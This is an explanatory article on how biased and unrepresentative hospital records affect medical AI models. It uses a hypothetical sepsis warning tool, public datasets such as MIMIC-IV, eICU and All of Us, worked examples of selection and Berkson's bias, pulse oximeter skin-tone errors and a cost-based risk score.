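# Biased and unrepresentative hospital data in medical AI: effects on patient subgroups and how a dataset can be justified

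## How hospital records become training data

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from the records or images of past patients and applies them to new ones. A typical system estimates the chance that a person has a disease or will soon develop one, and doctors use the estimate to decide whether to order a test, prescribe a drug or monitor the patient more closely. Companies, university groups or hospital staff train these systems on data from many thousands of patients, usually from a few hospitals that agreed to share it. Patients elsewhere may be older or poorer, and their hospitals may use different machines and keep records differently. A model can therefore perform well on the data it learned from but poorly on other patients, especially those from groups that the contributing hospitals rarely see.

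Suppose a company builds a warning tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Two teaching hospitals in a city give it the records of 100,000 admissions, and it plans to sell the tool to all ten hospitals in the region, some of them rural. The two city hospitals are its partner sites, meaning hospitals, clinics or health systems that supply data to a developer. The target population is all the patients on whom the developer plans to use the model, which here means everyone admitted to the ten hospitals, say 200,000 people a year. The company would have to argue that records from two hospitals suffice for all ten.

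### From the ward to the dataset

Nurses, laboratories and billing staff create hospital records to treat patients and get paid, and the systems that store them suit those purposes. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli et al., 2023) describes step by step how one American hospital's records became a research dataset. Commercial projects differ in detail but have to solve the same problems.

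The first step is getting permission to share the records. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the hospital's ethics board approved the sharing and waived the need to ask each patient for consent. Researchers who want the data must complete training in research on human participants and sign an agreement not to pass the data on or try to identify anyone. The invented company would need a similar contract with each of its hospitals.

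The MIT team then copied the records to its own servers from the hospital's central data warehouse and a separate bedside system in intensive care, and wrote scripts to merge the two sources. It included patients who had come through the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2019, and left out anyone under 18 at the first visit and people on a list for enhanced protection. These rules determine which patients a model can learn from. For example, the dataset leaves out a patient who came in for planned surgery and never went through either department.

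Next the team removed information that could identify patients. The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, lists 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and locations. The team gave patients random numbers, shifted all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, and ran two algorithms over the doctors' notes, blanking out anything that either one flagged. These steps protect patients but limit what later users can learn. Users can still see the time between two blood tests on one patient, but they can't tell whether two patients were in the hospital during the same week. The team also cut the "Social History" section from discharge summaries because it raised the risk of re-identification, so researchers can't use it to study how a model performs for people in difficult circumstances.

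A model also needs a label, the recorded answer it is trained to predict. If the two city hospitals recorded sepsis in 5,000 of their 100,000 admissions, the tool learns from 5,000 cases labeled "yes" and 95,000 labeled "no". Diagnoses in MIMIC-IV come from billing, where trained staff read the signed notes and assign up to 39 standard codes per hospital stay. Johnson and colleagues warn against relying on the order of those codes, since the billing department has little incentive to rank them by importance. Records of deaths after discharge come partly from the Massachusetts state registry, so a former patient who died in another state may count as a survivor.

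Finally, the developer divides the data into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, used only at the end to evaluate it. The company might keep back 20,000 of its admissions for testing. It should divide the data by patient, not by admission, because the same person could otherwise appear in both sets and make the test too easy. The MIMIC-IV team did this in 2022, when it withheld 15,748 patients and all 23,093 of their hospital stays as an internal test set, according to the release notes in *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024).

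### Why developers end up with few hospitals

Researchers must seek permission again for each hospital they add to a dataset. In *Bias by Design?*, Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés (2025) looked for bias in a Spanish national programme on diseases of old age. They name European privacy law, the time ethics committees take, and the difficulty of recruiting enough participants as obstacles to collecting data. They write that even when these obstacles are overcome, there is often too little data to train a model. *Toward the Use of Real‐World Data for Regulatory and HTA Decision‐Making*, which draws on six EU-funded projects, adds that institutions interpret the same European law differently and that some forbid data to leave the country. Data holders also tend to have their own review boards and fees, as *Standardising Access to Sensitive Data with Machine-Actionable Access Conditions* explains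 with examples from the Netherlands.

These delays can last for years. *Genomic data sharing in research across Europe* describes a project that requested health and genetic data at sites in several countries. After more than two years, most of the data were still unavailable. In the United States, a project to merge three groups of World Trade Center rescue workers and match them with 13 state cancer registries spent two years and seven and a half months on legal agreements, according to *Combining Three Cohorts of World Trade Center Rescue/Recovery Workers*. That project did not involve AI, but a developer seeking data from 13 hospitals would face much the same kind of paperwork.

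Differences in record formats add to the work of combining data from many hospitals. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes data from 208 American hospitals. Every hospital's laboratory tests had to fit one shared list of 158, and the hospitals still differed in what they recorded and how completely. So developers have good reason to return to hospitals they already know. MIT and Beth Israel Deaconess produced earlier versions of MIMIC before the current one, and all 208 hospitals in the eICU database were customers of the same Philips service. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, think cost, logistics and privacy often make fully representative data unattainable. They mention the Epic Sepsis Model, which is used across the United States but was trained on data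 from three health systems.

Two kinds of error can enter as hospital records become training data. One is selection bias, a difference between the patients in the data and the target population caused by how patients came to be included. In the Spanish programme, most participants lived in towns, largely because the hospitals that ran the studies were there.

Measurement bias is a systematic error in recorded inputs or outcomes, and it often differs between sites or groups. Arias-Duart and colleagues give the example of a hospital with its own diagnostic style, whose labels may not be valid elsewhere.

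Selection bias and inaccurate records can each harm a model without the other. If the company had a fair sample of patients from all ten hospitals, but staff at every hospital failed to code the milder cases of sepsis, the tool would learn to overlook mild sepsis despite the absence of selection bias. If the company used only records from the two city hospitals, the data would include few rural patients even if every record were perfect.

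### Measuring accuracy

The sepsis tool gives each patient a probability, and the developer picks a decision threshold above which the tool triggers an alert. The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss an ill patient than to disturb a well one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a patient with cancer.

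Once a threshold is set, sensitivity and specificity describe the model's results. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. If 1,000 of the 20,000 admissions in the company's test set involve sepsis and the tool flags 800 of them, its sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model leaves unflagged. If the tool leaves 17,100 of the other 19,000 admissions unflagged, its specificity is 90%. It has then also flagged 1,900 admissions without sepsis, so fewer than a third of its 2,700 alerts are correct. The rarer the disease, the smaller that share becomes, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

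The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random ill patient above a random well one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With an AUROC of 0.85, the tool would give the higher score to the patient with sepsis in 85 of 100 such pairs. ADNEX scored 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, a model with a high AUROC can still have a serious fault. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, although every woman would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. They also reject the idea that a model is useful once its AUROC reaches a certain value.

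Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a sepsis tool gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk, about 100 of them should turn out to have sepsis. If 200 do, the tool is underestimating their risk by half, no matter how well it ranks patients by risk.

All four measures can also be calculated for a subgroup, meaning patients who share a feature such as age band, sex, ethnicity, disease type or place of care. If 60 of the 1,000 sepsis cases in the test set are in people over 85 and the tool flags 36 of them, its sensitivity in that subgroup is 60%, which the overall figure of 80% does not show. With so few cases the estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 71%.

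### Held-out patients and new hospitals

A model nearly always looks better on the data used to build it than on other data. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) used data from a trial of 20,207 injured patients to build models that predicted death within 28 days from four real predictors and ten that were pure noise. A model built on all the patients had an AUROC of 0.815. When they built models on small samples and tested each on its own sample, the apparent AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. The models had overfitted, meaning they had fitted chance patterns in their samples.

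Internal validation guards against this by testing the model on patients from the same source whose records were not used to train it. The company's 20,000 held-out admissions serve that purpose. Collins and colleagues dislike the usual random split because it wastes data when the dataset is small and adds little when it is large, and because researchers may be tempted to repeat it until they get a result they like. They prefer methods that train on all the data and use resampling to estimate the optimism in the model's measured performance. They also object to calling the held-out data "independent", since it comes from the same source as the training data.

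That objection matters a great deal for hospital data. The company's test patients came from the same two hospitals as its training patients, had their blood tested in the same laboratories and got their diagnosis codes from the same staff. If rural patients are missing from the training set, they are missing from the test set too. If the coders overlooked mild sepsis, the tool will be scored as correct when it also overlooks it. Internal validation can show that what the tool learned holds for other patients of these two hospitals, but it cannot detect either bias.

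External validation means testing a finished model on data from a place that supplied none of its training data. Many statisticians also count testing on data from a later period at the same hospital, though this is a weaker test for a tool that will be used elsewhere. External validation can reveal faults that an internal test would miss. Collins and colleagues cite a validation study that found the Framingham score for heart disease overestimated risk for men of all ages. Britain's health guidance body recommended the score at the time.

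A model that performs well at one new hospital may not perform well at the next, because performance varies with place and time. Collins and colleagues argue that a model should be validated in each setting where it will be used, on data that represent that setting. Testing the sepsis tool at a third teaching hospital in the same city would count as external validation but would show very little about how it performs at the rural hospitals. Collins and colleagues also think that a developer can sometimes skip an immediate external test if the original data are large and representative of the target population and the internal validation is sound. This exception does not apply to the company, because its data are not representative.

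Developers with several sites can use an intermediate method: they train on all but one site, test on the one left out, and repeat until each site has been left out once. A British COVID-19 model was tested this way on 74,944 patients in nine regions, and its AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77 in every round. The company had only two partner sites, both city teaching hospitals, so it could run only two rounds.

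### Three public datasets

Outside researchers can rarely access a company's data, so many experiments on these problems use datasets that anyone with the right training can apply for. One is MIMIC-IV, the Boston dataset whose construction is described above. The current version covers 2008 to 2022 and includes 364,627 patients, 546,028 hospitalisations and 94,458 intensive care stays. It has laboratory results, drugs and bedside measurements for the same patients over time, but all of it comes from one hospital.

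The eICU database covers 200,859 intensive care stays at 208 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015, all of which used a Philips service that lets doctors monitor patients remotely. Sepsis is the largest diagnosis group. The 46 hospitals with fewer than 100 beds make up 22% of the hospitals but only 6% of the stays, while the 19 teaching hospitals make up 9% of the hospitals and 26% of the stays. Staff had to enter bacterial culture results by hand, and 89% of the hospitals have none on file, which makes eICU harder to use for studying infection.

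All of Us, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), enrols volunteers across the country with their consent. NIH (2026) reported that researchers could use data on more than 747,000 participants, including nearly 482,000 health records, and that 86% of participants came from groups that research has historically neglected. That share is less informative than it seems because the definition includes women and older adults. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (Bick, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes health records from over 50 care organisations, converted to one common format.

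Volunteers are not a random sample, however diverse they are, and *Access to oral health care and its social determinants across the lifespan* notes that the programme does not use survey sampling to make its participants nationally representative. According to *Characterizing Social Determinants of Health in GI Cancer Surgery*, about a third joined directly rather than through a partner institution, and their health records may not transfer automatically. Further growth is in doubt because the programme's budget has been cut, by 72% according to The Next Web's *NIH unveils the world’s largest genomics-and-health database* (2026).

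## Which hospitals and patients enter the data

The people whose records train a model differ from the people who fall ill in a region because patients must pass a series of filters to enter the data. A hospital has to join the project. A patient has to live near it and seek care there, and a doctor has to admit them and often order a particular test. Some datasets also require consent, and researchers usually discard records with too many gaps. Small differences at each step compound. If rural patients were 10% less likely than city patients to pass each of seven filters, they would be less than half as likely to enter the data.

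### Seven filters

Hospitals that take part in AI research are mostly large, urban and academic. Brown and Davis (2025), in *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, searched three databases for work published between January 2010 and April 2025 and found only 26 studies on AI for rural health. Fourteen built or tested a predictive model, and 12 described data infrastructure. Half mentioned a lack of data or analytic resources as a limitation. By one common definition, about 43 million Americans live in rural counties, which make up 61% of US counties. A developer would have to negotiate much the same contract with a 40-bed hospital as with a 1,000-bed one but would get far fewer records.

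A hospital's neighbourhood determines much of its mix of patients. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared emergency visits by Black and White adults at two teaching hospitals, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and the University of Michigan's hospital in Ann Arbor. Black patients made 27% of these visits in Boston and 19% in Ann Arbor. At both hospitals the median White patient was nine years older than the median Black patient. Training data from either hospital would therefore include relatively few elderly Black patients.

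People who live near a hospital may still not seek care or be able to afford it. Brown and Davis describe a shortage of general practitioners and specialists in rural America and a run of hospital closures, which planned cuts to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, will probably worsen. It is hard to measure how many people are missing from the data for these reasons, because someone who never reaches a doctor leaves no record. Maternal health gives an idea of the scale. About 287,000 women died from pregnancy or childbirth in 2020, 94% of them in low- and middle-income countries. Developers, however, collect their training data mainly at well-equipped specialist centres, according to *Artificial intelligence for predicting and preventing adverse pregnancy outcomes* (Bashir, Salad and colleagues, 2026).

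The Boston hospital admitted patients after 51% of White visits and 36% of Black visits. Much of that gap reflects differences in age and illness, so Chang and colleagues paired each Black patient's visit, where they could, with a White patient's visit that matched it on age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency). In the matched pairs, the hospital admitted 37.7% of White patients and 35.0% of Black patients. Triage scores may be biased, but matching without them gave similar results. The company's sepsis tool is trained only on admissions, so a gap like this would exclude some Black patients who were about as ill as the White patients in its data.

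Doctors also decide who gets tested. In the matched Boston visits, they ordered a blood culture, which looks for bacteria in the blood, for 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients. They ordered a test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, for 17.2% of White patients and 19.3% of Black patients. The differences are small, and the records don't show what caused them. A developer must still decide how to handle patients who had no blood culture. Treating them as free of infection makes some labels wrong, while excluding them would discard about nine in ten of these visits and produce a model that is valid only for people whom a doctor already suspected of infection.

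Consent affects who enters research programmes more than who enters hospital datasets such as MIMIC-IV, for which an ethics board waived it. UK Biobank recruited about 500,000 volunteers aged 40 to 69, and 94% of them are White, according to *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records* (Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues, 2025). In All of Us, 20% of participants are Black. Only 287,012 of the 410,235 people enrolled in the release that the team used had electronic health records, so a model that needs records would lose 30% of participants.

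Researchers often apply the last filter themselves by requiring a minimum amount of data per patient, such as one recorded diagnosis or several years of visits. Acitores Cortina and colleagues applied 19 such rules, one at a time, to four databases with about 12 million patients. At Cedars-Sinai, a large hospital system in Los Angeles, 41% of 4 million patients had a recorded diagnosis, 33% had a medication and 18% had records covering at least six years. Sixteen of the 19 rules removed significantly more Black patients than White patients there. In All of Us, another of the databases, most groups shrank at a similar rate. The racial comparison at Cedars-Sinai is incomplete because 36% of its patients had no recorded race, and the rules removed these patients most often. The team advises researchers to apply only the rules they need and to publish the size of each group before and after applying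 them.

Such rules also select sicker patients. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics at hospitals in one urban system. Severely ill patients, in class 4 on the anaesthetists' scale, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients, in class 1. A rule that requires many results will therefore keep the severely ill patients and drop many of the healthy ones. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* suggests keeping patients who also get their primary care from the same organisation, because their records are fuller. In the company's case, that rule would remove most of the city hospitals' rural patients, because their family doctors work elsewhere.

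### Where the data come from

Stanford researchers Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020), in *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, reviewed 74 studies from 2015 to 2019 that had trained diagnostic models on US patients. They could tell where the patients came from in 56 of the studies. California supplied patients to 22 studies, Massachusetts to 15 and New York to 14, while 34 states supplied none. About 71% of the 56 studies used patients from at least one of these three states, and 60% used patients from no other state, according to Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020). About a fifth of Americans live in the three states.

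The remaining 18 studies used only cohorts that spanned several states, so some of their patients may have come from the 34 states that seem to be missing. The researchers did not test whether the models performed worse in those states.

A second count, by Celi, Cellini and colleagues (2022) in *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities*, covered clinical AI papers published worldwide in 2019. They used a language model to narrow 30,576 search results to 7,314, then read two random samples of 300 by hand. Among the papers that named their data source, 40.8% used American data and 13.7% used Chinese data. The American share is rough, because it was 48.8% in one sample and 32.7% in the other, a larger gap than chance would normally produce in samples of that size.

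A more recent count covers medical imaging competitions, where researchers often test their methods. The organisers release a set of scans, and teams try to build the best model for a given task. Other researchers then reuse the scans for years. In *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) examined 458 tasks from competitions held between 2018 and 2023. American data appeared in 70% of tasks, Chinese data in 16% and data from Africa in 1.0%; a task could draw on several countries. The median task used scans from a single centre, and only 26% of tasks reported the patients' ages.

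The mix of countries varies with the kind of AI. In *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a review of 390 clinical AI studies, 32% of the models came from China, Taiwan or Hong Kong, 22% from the European Union and 18% from the United States. By contrast, 19 of the 30 studies in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* used American records, and half of the 30 used notes from intensive care. The most likely reason is that MIMIC is one of the few large collections of doctors' notes available to outsiders. Only 16% of the models in the 390-study review used open data, which may be why American sources make up a smaller share there.

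Public abdominal CT scans also come mostly from Western countries, with about 75% from the United States, Canada and Europe, according to *State of abdominal CT datasets*. Poor countries are barely represented anywhere. In *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, a review of 171 studies, no patient group came from a low-income country. Commercial eye-imaging tools have at least been tested on data from a wider range of countries. The 192 validation datasets in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* came from 31 countries, and a quarter were from low- and middle-income countries.

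### When selection is harmless

A dataset can be badly unbalanced and still teach a model the right thing. Statisticians work out when this happens with a selection indicator, S, which is 1 for a patient in the data and 0 for everyone else in the target population. Let X stand for the inputs that the model uses, such as age, temperature and blood results, and let Y be the outcome, 1 for sepsis and 0 for no sepsis. The company wants to know P(Y | X), the probability of sepsis given the inputs, for patients across the region. Its data only let it estimate P(Y | X, S = 1), the same probability among the patients it happens to have. Bayes' rule connects the two:

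P(Y | X, S = 1) = P(Y | X) × P(S = 1 | X, Y) / P(S = 1 | X)

The fraction at the end equals 1 if patients with sepsis are exactly as likely to be in the data as patients without it who have the same inputs. Selection then depends only on X, and the company can learn the correct risk from a skewed sample. Suppose people over 85 make up 12% of admissions in the region but only 6% of the company's data. If age is one of the inputs and nothing else affects who gets in, the tool learns the right risks for very old patients, though less precisely because it has fewer examples. A model too simple to fit all ages well would still fit best at the ages with the most records.

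The second condition, common support, is that every kind of patient in the target population must also appear in the data. If the company's data included no patients over 85, P(S = 1 | X) would be zero for them and the formula would fail. The tool would still produce a number for a 90-year-old, but only by extrapolating from younger people.

A model can be biased if its inputs leave out something that is related to both who reaches the hospital and who is ill. Suppose poorer patients are less likely to reach the two city hospitals, and are also more likely to have sepsis than richer patients with the same age, temperature and blood results. If income is not an input, the tool will underestimate the risk for the region as a whole. Checking for this would require data on patients' circumstances, the kind of information that the MIMIC-IV team had to remove from its discharge summaries to protect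 privacy.

In *Sample selection bias in machine learning for healthcare*, Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2025) use Bianca Zadrozny's scheme, in which a patient's selection into the data can depend on the features X, the label Y, both, or neither. They count selection that depends only on X as bias too, because it gives the data the wrong mix of patients.

When selection depends on Y alone, it distorts the risks in a predictable way. Suppose the two hospitals send the company every admission with sepsis but only one in five of the others. Take 1,000 patients of a kind whose true risk is 5%. All 50 with sepsis enter the data along with 190 of the other 950, so the risk in the data is 50 out of 240, or 21%. The odds of sepsis rise fivefold for every kind of patient. The ranking of patients by risk, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same, but calibration is lost because the predicted risks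 are too high. A developer who knows the sampling rate can correct them by dividing the predicted odds by five.

Selection on both X and Y is much harder to repair. Suppose the only rural patients in the company's data are those whom rural doctors transferred to the city. Of 1,000 rural admissions, 50 have sepsis, and doctors transfer 20 of them, along with 47 of the other 950. In the company's data, 20 of 67 rural patients have sepsis, or 30%, compared with 5% of all rural admissions. The tool would learn to treat a rural address as a strong warning sign and would send rural hospitals many false alerts. Collecting more years of transfers would make the company more confident in the 30% figure without correcting it.

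Most of the seven filters probably work this last way to some degree. A doctor decides whether to admit or test someone partly by how ill they look, which is related to the outcome and often not recorded.

### Berkson's bias

Selection can also create a link between two unrelated diseases. The American physician and statistician Joseph Berkson described this effect in 1946, and hospital data are particularly prone to it.

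In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, two independent diseases, A and B, each affect 10% of the population. The local hospital admits 50% of people with either disease or both, and 5% of people with neither.

| Group | People in the town | Share admitted | Inpatients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| A only | 900 | 50% | 450 |
| B only | 900 | 50% | 450 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 5% | 405 |

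In the town, 10% of people have B whether or not they have A. Among inpatients, B affects 10% of those with A (50 of 500) but about 53% of those without A (450 of 855). This is because inpatients without A must be in hospital for some other reason, which is often B. A model trained on the hospital's records would associate A with a lower risk of B, as if A protected against it. The effect doesn't depend on people with both diseases being admitted at the same rate as people with one. If the hospital admitted 75% of people with both, the share of inpatients with A who have B would rise only to 14%.

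How much this matters depends on where the model is used. Inside the same hospital, 10% and 53% are the correct frequencies, so the model should predict them. In a family doctor's surgery, the same model would give everyone without A a 53% chance of having B when the true chance is 10%.

A model trained at one hospital can also be wrong at another, even if both serve people with the same diseases at the same rates. Suppose a rural hospital admits 20% of people with neither disease, because many live too far away to be sent home at night. For every 10,000 people, it would admit 1,620 with neither disease, and only 22% of its inpatients without A would have B. A model trained at the first hospital would estimate their risk of B at more than twice the true figure.

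### Simulating selection bias

Researchers have done little about selection bias in medical AI. When Chauhan and colleagues searched the PubMed database in February 2024, they found 14,023 articles on risk prediction with machine learning. Only 138 mentioned selection or participant bias, and three of those offered a remedy, each specific to its own problem.

The harm is hard to measure directly because the missing patients' outcomes are unknown. The team therefore created selection bias on purpose in three datasets: an artificial one with 25 random inputs, 70,692 responses about diabetes from a US telephone survey, and 20,352 Mexican records of people with suspected COVID-19. In each, it marked between 5% and 40% of patients as excluded, trained neural networks on the rest and tested them on everyone. For comparison, it also tested a model only on patients like those in the training data.

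Ignoring the bias lowered AUROC by an average of just over 7% on the artificial data (22% in the worst setting), 3% on the diabetes data (more than 10% in the worst setting) and 2% on the COVID-19 data (more than 6% in the worst setting).

The artificial result is extreme because the team included a patient only when the outcome disagreed with a second rule computed from the inputs. The opposite of that rule therefore predicts the outcome perfectly among the included patients and is always wrong among the excluded ones. A model cannot learn this from the included patients, and three of the best standard corrections scored about 50% on the excluded group, no better than a coin toss. In the two real datasets, each patient's probability of inclusion depended only on the inputs, which is much closer to the harmless case, and the losses were smaller. These datasets are probably the better guide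 to ordinary practice, although real filters may also depend on the outcome.

The usual remedy is to make the distribution of training patients resemble that of the target population. One method weights each patient by how common that kind of patient is in the target population relative to the data. Another trains the network on a representation of patients that hides whether they were selected, and a third fills in the missing outcomes with predictions. The team tried several versions of these methods. On all three datasets, filling in outcomes did worse than ignoring the bias, and three of the other methods did worse on one dataset each. One of the weighting methods matched the ideal on the diabetes data but did worse than the uncorrected model on the artificial data.

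Chauhan and colleagues give several reasons why balancing can make a model worse. Very large weights make training unstable, since a handful of unusual patients can dominate it. Excluded patients may also differ so much from the rest that forcing the two groups to look alike discards information the model needs. Sometimes correction is also unnecessary. If the company's data lacked healthy young people with normal temperatures and blood results, the tool would probably still classify them correctly, and any correction would only add noise. The team recommends always building an uncorrected model as well, to check whether the correction helps.

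The team's own proposal is to predict risk only for patients who resemble the training data. One network learns to identify these patients and a second predicts their risk, while doctors assess everyone else without the tool. On the real datasets, one version came within 0.005 of the ideal AUROC in every setting. The comparison favors this approach, though, because the team scored it only on the patients it accepted but scored the corrections on all patients, including the hardest ones.

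The team acknowledges that the approach could also deepen inequality if the rejected patients mostly belong to disadvantaged groups, but argues that those patients would still get ordinary care, which is better than care guided by a bad prediction. For the company, this could mean selling rural hospitals a tool that makes no prediction for many of their patients. The company would also need records from those hospitals, though not the outcomes, just to train the first network to identify which patients to reject.

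## How measurements and labels differ between hospitals

Measurement bias can make a model inaccurate even when its dataset has the right mix of patients. Devices differ between hospitals, and a device can be more accurate for some patients than for others. Missing test results can also introduce bias, because doctors rarely skip tests at random. The most troublesome errors are in the labels, which often record the care a patient received, or its cost, instead of the illness. If the labels are accurate, a developer can find faulty inputs by testing the model on the affected patients. Faulty labels are harder to find because the developer also uses them to check the model's predictions.

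### Devices that read differently

Two hospitals that X-ray the same chest will produce different images, because their detectors, exposure settings and patient positioning differ. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, examined four public collections of chest X-rays, three American and one Spanish. Most public collections contain images at much lower resolution than hospitals use, which can hide small nodules, and most lack any record of exposure settings. A developer may be unable to tell whether a difference between two hospitals' images comes from the patients or the machines. A model can also use these differences to recognise the hospital.

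Laboratories vary too. Bashir and colleagues list inconsistent laboratory standards and older equipment among the sources of error in AI for pregnancy care. The sepsis tool would probably use lactate, which builds up in the blood during severe infection. If a rural laboratory's method gave results 15% higher than the city laboratory's, the tool would overestimate the risk of every rural patient who had the test.

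The pulse oximeter is the best-documented source of faulty input. It clips to a fingertip, shines light through it and estimates blood oxygen from the amount absorbed, but melanin also absorbs some of the light. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five types of fingertip oximeter that England's National Health Service had given to COVID-19 patients to use at home. In 24 intensive care units, they took 11,018 readings from 903 adults and paired each with a gold-standard measurement from arterial blood. They also measured skin tone with a handheld instrument.

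All five oximeter models read too high when oxygen was low. Patients with darker skin were up to 35 percentage points more likely to have a reading above 94% when their true level was 92% or less, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. False alarms were less common in patients with darker skin. The patients were critically ill, and poor circulation also affects oximeters, so the size of the errors may differ in people at home. An earlier American study, cited in *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, found a similar pattern. Among patients with readings of 92% to 96%, true oxygen was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients.

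The Intensive Care Society's *NIHR pulse oximetry study* (2026) describes the absolute differences as small but possibly significant for patients. A small difference can matter because many ill patients have oxygen levels close to the point at which doctors act. If a device reads three percentage points too high, a patient whose true level is 92% shows 95% and may be sent home.

A model trained on these oxygen readings learns the average risk for everyone with the same reading. Suppose that, among patients who show 93%, sepsis develops in 10% of those with lighter skin and 20% of those with darker skin, because the second group actually has less oxygen in their blood. If nine in ten of the company's patients at that reading have lighter skin, the tool learns a risk of 11%. That is about right for patients with lighter skin but little more than half the true risk for patients with darker skin.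 In a hospital where half the patients at that reading have darker skin, the average risk is 15%, so the tool would be badly calibrated for the hospital as a whole. The company can't easily correct for this, since hospitals don't routinely measure skin tone and recorded race is a rough substitute.

Regulators have moved slowly. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). It recommends that manufacturers test accuracy across the range of skin pigmentation and state on the label when a device performs comparably across that range, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA thought some oximeters already on sale would meet the recommendations without changes, and it offered to review new labelling for those within 30 days.

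None of this is binding, and the FDA's 2013 guidance remains in place until the agency finalises the draft. In October 2026 the FDA put the final version in the second tier of its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The agency will publish documents in that tier if resources permit. In Britain, an editorial published with Martin's study said that regulation must catch up with the science, BMJ Group reported. Even with better devices, the old readings would remain in the records that developers use to train their models.

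### Values missing for a reason

Doctors order a test when they think the result will be useful, so the absence of a result is information. Statisticians call this informative missingness. Suppose doctors at the two city hospitals order a lactate test for 2,000 of every 10,000 admissions, and 400 of the tested patients have sepsis. Among the 8,000 untested patients, 100 have it. The risk is 20% for tested patients and 1.25% for untested ones, before anyone looks at a result. A model whose inputs show which patients were tested will use this difference, which is a valid predictor of sepsis at the city hospitals.

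The tool may be wrong at the rural hospitals. If one of them tests every patient on admission, having a result no longer reflects a doctor's suspicion, but the tool will still estimate a higher risk for everyone who has one. If another closes its laboratory at night, the tool will treat a patient who arrives at 2 a.m. with sepsis like the city's untested patients, only 1.25% of whom were ill. The tool would fail because of how the hospitals organise testing, even if sepsis were equally common in all of them.

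Many models need a number in every field, so developers often fill in missing values, a step called imputation. The simplest method is to use the average of the recorded values. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports a mean HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, of 5.9% in 43,539 White patients and 6.4% in 6,079 Black patients. A developer who filled missing results in this sample with the overall average would enter about 5.96% for each one, which is 0.06 points above the White average and 0.44 points below the Black average. A patient with a missing result and a true value of 10%, well into the diabetic range, would also get 5.96%, which is below the usual threshold for diagnosing diabetes.

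Better methods predict each missing value from the patient's other data. They reduce the error but still pull unusual patients' values towards those typical of patients with similar records. They also assume that untested patients resemble tested patients with the same recorded data. That assumption fails when a doctor orders a test because of something unrecorded, such as the look of a patient's skin. The errors can cancel out on average, so a developer who checks only the mean of the filled-in values may find nothing wrong. But the errors fall mostly on people with extreme values, who are often the patients the tool is meant to find.

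The developer could instead leave a missing lactate value blank and flag it as missing in the model's input, but the model would learn the testing habits of the partner sites. The developer could find out how much this matters by comparing testing rates at all ten hospitals. It could also pay for a lactate test on a random sample of admissions, including patients whose doctors saw no need for one.

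### A risk score trained on cost

A proxy label is a recorded quantity that developers use in place of the one they want to predict. Obermeyer's team could study one closely because, unusually, it had a commercial algorithm's inputs and outputs and the quantity the algorithm was built to predict. Many American health systems use similar algorithms to choose patients for care management programmes, which offer extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year.

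The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not race, to predict total medical spending in the next. The hospital in the study automatically put patients above the 97th percentile of the score forward for its programme and referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who decided whether to enrol them. The team followed primary care patients from 2013 to 2015 and compared their scores with their later medical costs and with how ill they were.

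The algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, it cost $35,541 and $34,059 respectively. But the scores were a poor measure of illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

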